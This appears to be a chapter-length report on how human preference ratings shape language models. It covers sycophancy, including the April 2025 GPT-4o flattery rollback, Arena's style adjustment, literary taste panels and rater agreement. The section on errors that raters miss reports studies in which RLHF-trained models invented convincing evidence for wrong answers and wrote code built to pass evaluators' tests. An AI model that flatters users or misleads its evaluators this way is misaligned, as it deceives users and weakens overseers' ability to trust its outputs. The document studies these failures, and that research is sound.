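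| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with true claims. People in five countries made the choices in Community Alignment, and they showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Arena's visitors are the clearest exception, since they favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

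A small gap can still have a large effect after training. Among pairs that differed in agreement, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena. Under the assumptions of the earlier 60% example, training at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 97%. A reward model might limit the damage if it could distinguish true claims from false ones. Otherwise, it may learn from the valid claims that agreement is good in general. The researchers recommend more representative panels and rebalancing the data by the validity of users' claims, but they did not train a model to test either remedy.

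Better comparisons would not remove every cause of sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, with no further training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a user stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average.

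### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Its GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Because OpenAI made the changes together and has not published the weight of each signal, outsiders cannot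 tell how much the ratings contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, gave a more general explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. The most useful of several warnings came from the company's expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some of whom were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update.

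By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to offer some users early access in exchange for feedback.

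These changes did not end the problem, and the contractors on Project Lily were still working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic in 2026. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, on one standard test. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. Instructions to put accuracy first lowered this to 54.8%.

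Naveed and Fain also offer evidence on why a user trial can miss sycophancy. They assigned each of about 400 people to one of four versions of the model: ordinary, accuracy-first, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Half the participants discussed policy questions with it, such as a four-day week, and half used it to improve two emails. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one.

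Extra flattery did not raise ratings, but a model that resisted the user was rated somewhat lower. A company relying on these ratings would see no reason to reject the strongly sycophantic version and some reason to reject the accurate one. Participants had little chance to notice false answers, though, because they were discussing opinions and emails. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

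### Arena and the adjustment for style

Arena ranks models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes, so anything that wins votes raises a model's rank. In August 2024 its researchers asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, reports that GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose when they controlled for length and markdown, the marks that produce headings, lists and bold text.

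The adjustment adds terms for style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

Each s is a difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and each w is the effect of that difference, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which gives it a lead of 0.405 in the ordinary ranking. If A's answers are longer, and votes on other models show that an answer with this much extra length wins 60% of the time because of length alone, the length term accounts for the whole 0.405 and the two models tie in the adjusted ranking.

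This method assumes that the effect of length is separate from the effect of content. If models that write longer answers also include more useful facts, the adjustment may remove credit for those facts too. The adjustment also changes only the ranking, so a reward model trained on the original votes will still learn the voters' preference for length, unless the developer includes similar terms in training and omits them when scoring new answers.

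The most public dispute about style on Arena concerned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta announced the model in April 2025, it cited a second place in Arena's ranking. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release for download. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Meta had disclosed the tuning in small print, but Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and revised its rules. When Arena later tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

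With the style adjustment, the experimental version ranked fifth instead of second, still far above 32nd. The remaining gap may reflect a difference in substance, but the adjustment also ignored emojis and tone. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to count emojis and grade answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers for reasons it has not measured.

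### Whether style is part of quality

Many users would object to treating all these features as errors. Li and colleagues, who devised the style adjustment, accept that style is a legitimate part of what people prefer. A longer answer may contain more information, and a numbered list makes a procedure easier to follow. In a draft study of demand for the models on Arena, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's gain from better models to improvements in intelligence, and 71% for coding, which leaves a substantial share for other qualities.

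One way to tell whether a feature that raters reward is part of an answer's quality is to ask whether they would still prefer the answer after learning more about it. A cook who likes numbered steps in a recipe will still like them after making the dish. Someone who trusted a confident answer will probably change their mind on learning that the date in it is wrong, because they valued the confidence as a sign of accuracy. A preference for length may or may not pass this test, since some readers want a full explanation and others choose the longer answer because they assume it contains more.

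Different rater preferences should be corrected in different ways, and comparisons alone cannot show which correction each one needs. Removing the preference for lists entirely would make some answers worse, so it makes more sense to reward lists only where they help. A confident tone should not be rewarded when the facts are wrong, even if readers enjoy it.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters sometimes don't have enough time to find an error that would make them reject an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to find.

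In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. There were 35 of them, all native English speakers with experience of such work, and many were teachers, writers or editors. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. These evaluators were ten students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

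The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model based on people's judgments of the same kind of task and the other using a reward model based on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a trial had shown that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. In all three cases, training led evaluators to approve more answers but hardly made the answers more correct.

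| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

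The claim that RLHF caused the increase is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other experiments, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism applies less to the figures from before RLHF, which were already high. Capable, motivated people given only three minutes approved more than 40% of the wrong answers on the reading task.

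Giving raters more time is an obvious correction, but it would be expensive for tens of thousands of comparisons. The correct answers in the reading dataset came from three to five people per question, working without a time limit. Where the correct answer is known, developers can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

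Wen and colleagues tried to detect bad code automatically with a method that examines a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the team's own programming model.

### Benefits that appear later

Some answers turn out to be more helpful than they first look. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 297 people write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them specify their reader and goals and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

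The demanding version led to better briefs. They scored 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale when graded by a language model, and 0.44 points higher when people graded a sample of 107. But people who used it rated the AI 0.34 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more taxing. They also wrote better second briefs, although they no longer had the extra support and spent no more time than the others.

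The low ratings may have been justified. These users spent about 28 minutes on average on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and some people would reasonably give up a small improvement to save 12 minutes. But these users gave their ratings before they wrote the second brief, so the ratings could not reflect any benefit there or what people remembered later. Three days afterwards, 65% of those who had used the demanding version could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half the participants answered this follow-up, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

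Help can also look better at first than it proves to be. Kewenig and colleagues cite field studies in which AI improved students' work while they had it but left them doing worse in exams without it. Developers also can't rely on people to predict which help will last. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people expected practising writing with an AI tool to help learners less than practising without AI. In the experiment, learners who had practised with the tool put in less effort but improved more on a writing test a day later.

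A developer who wants to reward lasting benefits therefore has to measure them, for example by testing what users remember or checking whether their code still works a month later. This is much harder than asking someone to choose between two answers. Many people don't come back for the follow-up, as happened in the Microsoft study, even though it offered some of those who returned an extra £30. A later success may also have little to do with any one answer, since the user will have had other help in between. And if results take a month to arrive, the developer may have already changed the model.

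## Literary and aesthetic quality

A preference panel can teach a language model the kind of writing its members like. Whether this is good writing depends partly on who is on the panel, because trained writers and ordinary readers often choose different passages. Comparisons may also be a poor way to teach style. In one experiment, experts preferred the models' passages to other experts' work only after the models had been trained on whole books.

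### A contest in literary imitation

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared 28 writers with language models at imitating famous authors. All but one of the writers were students or graduates of American master's programmes in creative writing. They chose from a list of 50 authors that included Ernest Hemingway, Sally Rooney and Han Kang. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another passage. They then had to write that passage in the author's style, in 200 to 450 words. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

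GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one passage per author. The 28 writers then served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were another 131 people, all college-educated and recruited online in the United States and Britain. Nobody told the judges which passages came from a model. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided.

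In a second test, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into excerpts, which GPT-4o summarised. For each author, they trained a separate version of GPT-4o to write the excerpts from the summaries, leaving out the passage that the model would later have to write. The table gives the share of pairs in which most judges preferred the human passage.

| Source of the machine passage | Question | Experts | Lay judges |
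|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Which is better written? | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted model | Which is closer to the author's style? | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Model trained on the author's books | Which is better written? | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Model trained on the author's books | Which is closer to the author's style? | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but lay judges did not. The lay judges' 56% majority for the models is weak evidence of a preference, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. After the models were trained on the books, experts preferred their writing in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges did in 68.9%.

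The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The second test also used only GPT-4o and only living authors, which could explain part of the 45-point change in the experts' verdicts.

### What each group valued

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges most often wrote that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without explaining what made them so. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences.

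Experts wrote longer explanations and quoted more from the text. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and what an image contributed to the passage. They penalised repetition, overwriting and voices that sounded artificial. Two experts independently faulted the same imitation of the French memoirist Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

Experts and lay judges could disagree about the same quality in a passage. An expert praised the internet slang and self-mocking humour in one version of a story about a man called Kant for bringing the character to life. A lay judge had to reread that version and preferred the simpler one.

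Experts also agreed with one another about writing quality more than lay judges did. Their agreement ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for lay judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A panel of such experts would therefore give a reward model much more consistent data. But these experts were young, lived in one country and had similar training, so they may have agreed on the conventions of their schools. Those conventions change, and an expert panel from 1950 might have taught a model different preferences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades.

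Experts also do not always apply the standards they believe in. A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them machine-written passages they had preferred to a colleague's work. One writer realised they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more original one.

### Learning from books instead of choices

The models learned from the books by predicting the next word, as in supervised fine-tuning, without any comparisons. A 400-word excerpt records an author's choice of every word, rather than a single choice between two passages. It also contains rhythms and sentence patterns that a rater might enjoy but struggle to describe.

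Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that this training may have removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that helped experts tell machine prose from human prose. In that case, some of the improvement came from losing an assistant's habits rather than from learning a particular author's style. Researchers could test this by training a model on other novelists' books and asking it to imitate Rooney.

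The choice of books still reflected people's taste. The researchers and five doctoral students in English had selected acclaimed authors with distinctive styles, whose work editors and critics had already approved. The developers of *GLM-5* similarly relied on people when they added expert-written answers to their training data.

The experiment does not show that a model can write a good book, because the judges never read more than about 450 words at a time and the instructions supplied the events. The experiment also does not settle what style an assistant should use when nobody has named an author. A developer has to choose some default, and this is where a panel's preferences have the most influence.

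### A quiz with 86,000 judges

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz in which lay readers judged five pairs of short passages. Each pair had one passage by a human author, such as Cormac McCarthy or Ursula K. Le Guin, and one by a model. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the model's passages.

With so many participants, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends heavily on the choice of the five pairs. Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that the newspaper had asked an AI model to choose the human passages, and that some were not especially good. A different selection could easily have reversed such a small majority.

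In its comments on the results, the newspaper cited McCarthy's sentence "As well ask men what they think of stone" as an example of clunky human phrasing. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in *hot take problems with ai prose*, thought it was perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

The critic Chayka suggests in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"* that the quiz result may reflect readers' decline more than the models' progress, because a polluted internet has damaged people's ability to exercise taste. The quiz cannot test this, since nobody gave the same passages to readers before the internet existed.

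There is better evidence that readers share mistaken ideas about what human writing looks like. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery in which people identified poems as human or machine-written with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than chance. Read observes that they could therefore tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent, but got the labels backwards. Porter and Machery attribute this to shared, flawed rules of thumb. A larger panel would not correct this kind of error, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person.

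### Novelty and sense

One rule of thumb is that unusual wording is creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 trained writers to examine individual phrases in 100 passages of fiction. Half the passages came from *The New Yorker*. OLMo models, whose training text is public, wrote the other half from summaries of those passages. A phrase counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense by itself, fitted its context, and was surprising or original.

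The researchers also measured how rare each phrase's word sequences were in the trillions of words used to train the OLMo models. Rarer phrases were more likely to be rated creative, but only about 9% of judgments on the rarest quarter of phrases rated them creative. A quarter of the phrases rated creative were more common than average. One expert admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its physical image and foreboding, although its word sequences are fairly common.

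Rarer phrases in the OLMo models' writing were less likely to fit their context, while rarity made no difference to fit in the human writing. In a small follow-up with ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, GPT-5 described someone saying morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that did not fit the passage. The odds that an expert would call a phrase creative were about half as high for each of these two models as for human authors.

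Saakyan and colleagues compared expert and crowd preferences by having GPT-5 count original phrases and ill-fitting phrases in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one set, expert writers had chosen between human and machine imitations of famous authors. In the other, visitors to Arena had chosen between two models' writing. Experts tended to prefer passages with more original phrases, but their choices had no detectable relation to ill-fitting phrases. Arena's visitors tended to reject passages with more ill-fitting phrases. They also showed a weaker preference than the experts for original phrases, though this could be chance.

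Trained writers probably care at least as much as the public about whether a phrase fits. GPT-5 was poor at finding ill-fitting phrases and often marked different ones from the experts, so it may have missed the faults that mattered to them. The two groups also read different material. To compare their tastes properly, researchers would have to give both groups the same passages and have people mark the ill-fitting phrases.

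### Whether reward models recognise good writing

A panel's taste can affect a model only if the reward model learns it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models learn such taste, using WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. The texts range from poems and scripts to advertisements and eulogies.

Twenty language models wrote several answers to each request. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, and a 1 formulaic. The researchers kept a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one, the scores differed by at least one point,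 and the lengths were not too far apart. This filtering removed most other differences, so a reward model has to pick out the more creative or better-written text.

Four reward models that output only a number picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first. But 81.8% is the English score of the best of three such models. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, and all three averaged about 65% across both languages.

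Written reasoning probably doesn't explain the best model's success. One of the weaker models, from the same series and of the same size but built on a different language model, scored 56.8% in English. General-purpose language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, and those designed to reason did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1% in English.

There are also reasons for caution about the 52.7% figure. The paper reports almost identical English results, genre by genre, for two unrelated reward models, which looks like a copying error. One of these models was built to judge mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. Scores also varied widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8% for Chinese poetry. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that they are based on only 11 pairs.

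A reward model that scores near 50% may have learned nothing about taste, or it may have learned the taste of people other than the test's annotators. The annotators had instructions to reward originality, while ordinary raters may have preferred clear and predictable text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges chose the human passage over the prompted model's in only 44% of pairs, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would score poorly on a test based on the experts' verdicts.

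Reward models can learn something about expert taste from suitable data. Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers edit machine-written text, then trained reward models to score the edited version higher than the original. Saakyan and colleagues later found that passages these models scored higher contained more phrases that their own experts considered creative, and more that fitted their context.

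### Preferences that people struggle to put into words

Editing may work because it lets experts show a preference they could not easily state. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's taste written criteria leave out. They used real decisions about 2.8 million texts, such as prizes, acceptances, upvotes and citations, instead of hiring raters. They turned these decisions into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

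For every task they built three predictors of which texts people had favoured:

- The first used only computer programs, which might measure a story's paragraph structure or run the tests on a piece of code.
- The second added written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, and a language model scored each text against them.
- The third also received the full text, and learned directly from examples of texts that people had or hadn't favoured.

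Each predictor has all the information available to the one before it. If the second does better than the first, the difference shows how much people can describe that a program cannot check. If the third does better than the second, the text contains information about people's preferences that the written criteria don't cover.

Spangher and colleagues measured how often a predictor scored a favoured text above one that was not favoured, so guessing would score 0.5. For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, a predictor using the written criteria scored 0.665, and one using the full text scored 0.792. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the full text's improvement over guessing. The researchers call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

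A gap could simply mean that the researchers had overlooked some criteria. Four automatic methods proposed new ones in repeated rounds, and for the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665. To estimate what further rounds would add, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

value still to be found ≤ G × μ/(1 − μ)

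Here G is the improvement from the last round, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. The formula assumes that the more useful criteria generally turn up first. If the last round had added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals had been new, all future rounds together should add at most about 0.001. For the Reddit stories, the researchers estimated that the criteria would never exceed 0.668.

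The full-text predictor might also have relied on cues unrelated to quality. Horror prompts, for example, may attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. The researchers looked for such cues and corrected for them. They also tried better-worded criteria, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores, but none of these closed the gap.

### Gaps by field and by kind of judge

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference overall in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in fiction, humour and the assessment of academic papers. Some individual tasks had larger gaps, up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. The researchers were surprised that written criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what the full text could predict about upvotes on jokes. Programs did badly on jokes because misdirection, though easy to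 name, is hard to compute.

The kind of decision mattered as well as the field.

| Decision to predict | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Stories chosen for best-of lists | All |
| Upvotes on stories | 57% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |

The gaps were generally smallest for choices by curators and juries and largest for votes by large communities. Across 28 tasks, the size of the gap correlated with the number of people behind each decision (0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, the shared norms that members of a community learn by taking part and that change too often for anyone to write down.

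The gaps may have other explanations. Unlike people who upvote, a jury often has to defend its choice in words, which may favour work whose merits are easy to name. A large crowd also has varied tastes, which a single list of criteria may not describe. The researchers partly tested this by building separate criteria for subfields in eight tasks, which did not close the gaps. But for most tasks they had no data on individual judges, so they could not distinguish an unstated taste that everyone shares from differences between people.

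For best-of lists, the full text predicted curators' choices no better than the criteria did. This doesn't mean that anyone can write down how curators choose. Their choices were often the hardest to predict, so both predictors may have missed much of what mattered.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have isolated tacit knowledge, the kind that people use but cannot state. They ruled out several other explanations, but defined the gap only as what the criteria did not predict. No expert wrote criteria for the study, and a good fiction editor might have named qualities that the automatic methods missed. Upvotes and citations are imperfect measures of quality because they depend on how much attention a work receives.

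It is uncertain whether hired raters would show the same gaps. Spangher and colleagues suspect that people who know they are being studied rely more on reasons they can state when they choose. If so, a panel's choices might not reflect the part of taste that written criteria leave out, even though a reward model trained on those choices could learn preferences that nobody had explained.

What the written criteria miss can affect which story wins. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a master-and-apprentice scene first among 22 stories. The scene was half dialogue and had full marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full-text predictor's top choice was a quieter first-person story with the opposite strengths. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth. Nobody asked readers which of the two they preferred. On older stories with known upvotes,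 when the two predictors disagreed about the top story, the full-text predictor was right about three times for every two times the criteria were right. A later section covers why this matters for training with rubrics.

### Whether better judges would be enough

Developers could respond by hiring people with better taste. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity* proposed hiring professional editors or literary talent scouts. The commenter also suggested training on sales, awards and good critics' reviews, which resemble the decisions that Spangher and colleagues collected. A developer would still have to choose among these signals, because they reward different things. In academic research, the criteria that predicted citations agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes.

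Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who had started the discussion, called the proposal fundamentally wrong. He argued that taste is not a single quality, because people like different things, and that averaging the ratings of any group, however refined, produces work for an average member who may not exist. He compared this to declaring the Big Mac the ideal food. In his view, the only panel that avoids this problem has one member, the current user.

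He added that the problem gets worse as developers select more strongly. Suppose that half the variation in how much readers like a text is common to everyone and half is personal, and that both parts follow a bell curve. A large panel's average score then measures only the common part. If the panel picks the best of ten drafts, a typical reader will like it 1.09 standard deviations more than an average draft, compared with 1.54 if the reader had picked. With 10,000 drafts, the figures are 2.72 and 3.85, so the reader's loss grows from 0.45 to 1.13.

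The same example partly supports the commenter, since the panel's choice is still far better than a random draft. If 90% of the variation were common to all readers, the loss with 10,000 drafts would be only about 0.2. The dispute depends largely on how much taste people share. Gwern had asked a developer of a major image generator and a senior person at a language model company how much is shared, and neither knew. The agreement among Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts suggests that people with similar training share a good deal, at least when one passage is human and the other comes from a prompted model. An expert panel would then serve readers with similar taste better than others.

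The commenter accepted that training on ratings produces one aesthetic and that such training should not go too far. For variety, they suggested training models on literary works paired with reviews, so that a user could ask for work that a certain kind of critic would admire. Gwern replied that this would help only if the model learned individual reviewers' preferences, in which case developers might as well train it to learn every user's preferences. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, he reports that models have finally become useful for some of his own essays, and that intensive search combined with personalisation seems critical to getting beyond mediocre output.

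The designer and writer Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, questions whether ratings can produce taste. She admits that her education as a designer resembled a model's training, since she looked at thousands of images, learned to sort them by style, and received feedback from teachers and colleagues. But she thinks selectivity matters more than quantity, including in influences that seem irrelevant. While working on software, she kept looking at Belgian fashion from the 1990s, and she orders cardamom pastries because a former girlfriend grew up speaking Swedish at home. She notes that Anthropic's models have trained on at least 482,460 books, but that Claude Opus 4.8 has not written a story she enjoys more than Lydia Davis's.

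This is one reader's judgment, and few human writers would pass the same test. Nguyen's account of how people refine their taste has clearer consequences for panels. She draws on Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant to describe a judgment of taste as an attempt to persuade others, who may reply and change the speaker's mind. At Black Mountain College, the artist Josef Albers had students criticise one another's work before he did, so that they learned different ways of seeing. Raters usually work alone, and the reward model is trained only on their choices. Developers could let raters discuss difficult pairs before voting, but this would be slower and might lead raters to agree for social reasons.

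Nguyen also illustrates the risk of relying on one excellent judge. The editor Gordon Lish cut many of Raymond Carver's stories by half and helped make him famous as a minimalist. Lish's students then produced so much similar work that the critic Sven Birkerts complained of their slight, fragmented fiction. A model trained on Lish's choices could spread his style much further than his students did. Taste also changes once a style becomes dominant, so even a good panel's judgments may need replacing.

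### The case for popular taste

Some people would say that nothing needs correcting. If most readers prefer the clear passage to the difficult one, a company that serves the public has good reason to write clearly. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited lay judges because expert writers do not always represent the people who buy books. Someone who asks for a wedding speech needs to please the guests, few of whom will have studied creative writing. The lay judge who had to reread the story about Kant had found a real drawback of its style, even if the expert thought the style was worth the extra effort.

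Expert taste can also exclude people. Nguyen discusses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people cultivate refined preferences partly to gain social standing. She finds this too cynical as a complete explanation, but she also rejects what the film-maker John Waters called "the tyranny of good taste". She quotes with approval the critic Carl Wilson, who wants people to enjoy the variety of tastes, including those alien to them.

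Wilson's position is a reason to respect readers who love sentimental songs or formulaic thrillers, but also a reason not to give everyone the same thing. In the newspaper quiz, 54% of readers preferred one style. If a model started out using both styles equally, training on that preference at β = 0.1 would make it use the more popular one about 83% of the time. The other 46% of readers would rarely see the style they preferred, and even the majority might tire of a style they had liked in a quick comparison.

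Readers may also care who wrote a text, which blind comparisons deliberately hide. When the writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews learned that they had preferred machine prose, many came to value writing less for the quality of the finished text and more for the writer's effort and intention. People who receive a love letter or a condolence note would probably agree.

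## How far raters disagree, with each other and with themselves

Two raters who compare the same pair of answers typically agree on the better one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Some of the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but vague prompts, different ideas of helpfulness and differences of taste also contribute. The same rater can also give the same answer very different scores on different occasions.

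### Agreement rates

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a group of unscreened raters agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement was no higher among researchers when Stiennon and colleagues judged a set of summaries themselves. They agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their raters 77% of the time.

Agreement depends heavily on how much the two answers differ. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and a person's, but on only about 65% of the hardest, where the same model had written both. They agreed on about 95% of the cases they had discussed. Discussion can reveal a missed error, but it can also lead one person to give in.

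People also agree more about bad answers than good ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two Korean speakers scored each answer from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores 52.2% of the time, most often for the worst answers and least often for the best. As models improve, more comparisons will involve two good answers, so agreement may fall even if raters are just as careful.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and had chosen them for their writing quality without checking how well they agreed. The figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which Anthropic suspected were unrepresentative because its reward model also did worse on them than on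 the rest of the test data.

### Correcting for chance

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessers would agree. Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time. This looks worse than the 72.6% for InstructGPT, but two people guessing among four texts would agree only 25% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa, written κ, puts both figures on one scale:

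κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means people agree no more often than guessers would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. For Ziegler and colleagues, κ is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47. For the InstructGPT raters, it is (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.45, so the two groups agreed about equally well after correcting for chance. The table applies the same calculation to other figures, assuming guessers pick every option equally often.

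| Who judged | Options | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's unscreened raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| InstructGPT's training raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Researchers with one another (Ziegler and colleagues) | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with raters, on summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Researchers with crowdworkers (Anthropic) | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
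| Researchers with raters, on cheerful style (Ziegler and colleagues) | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |

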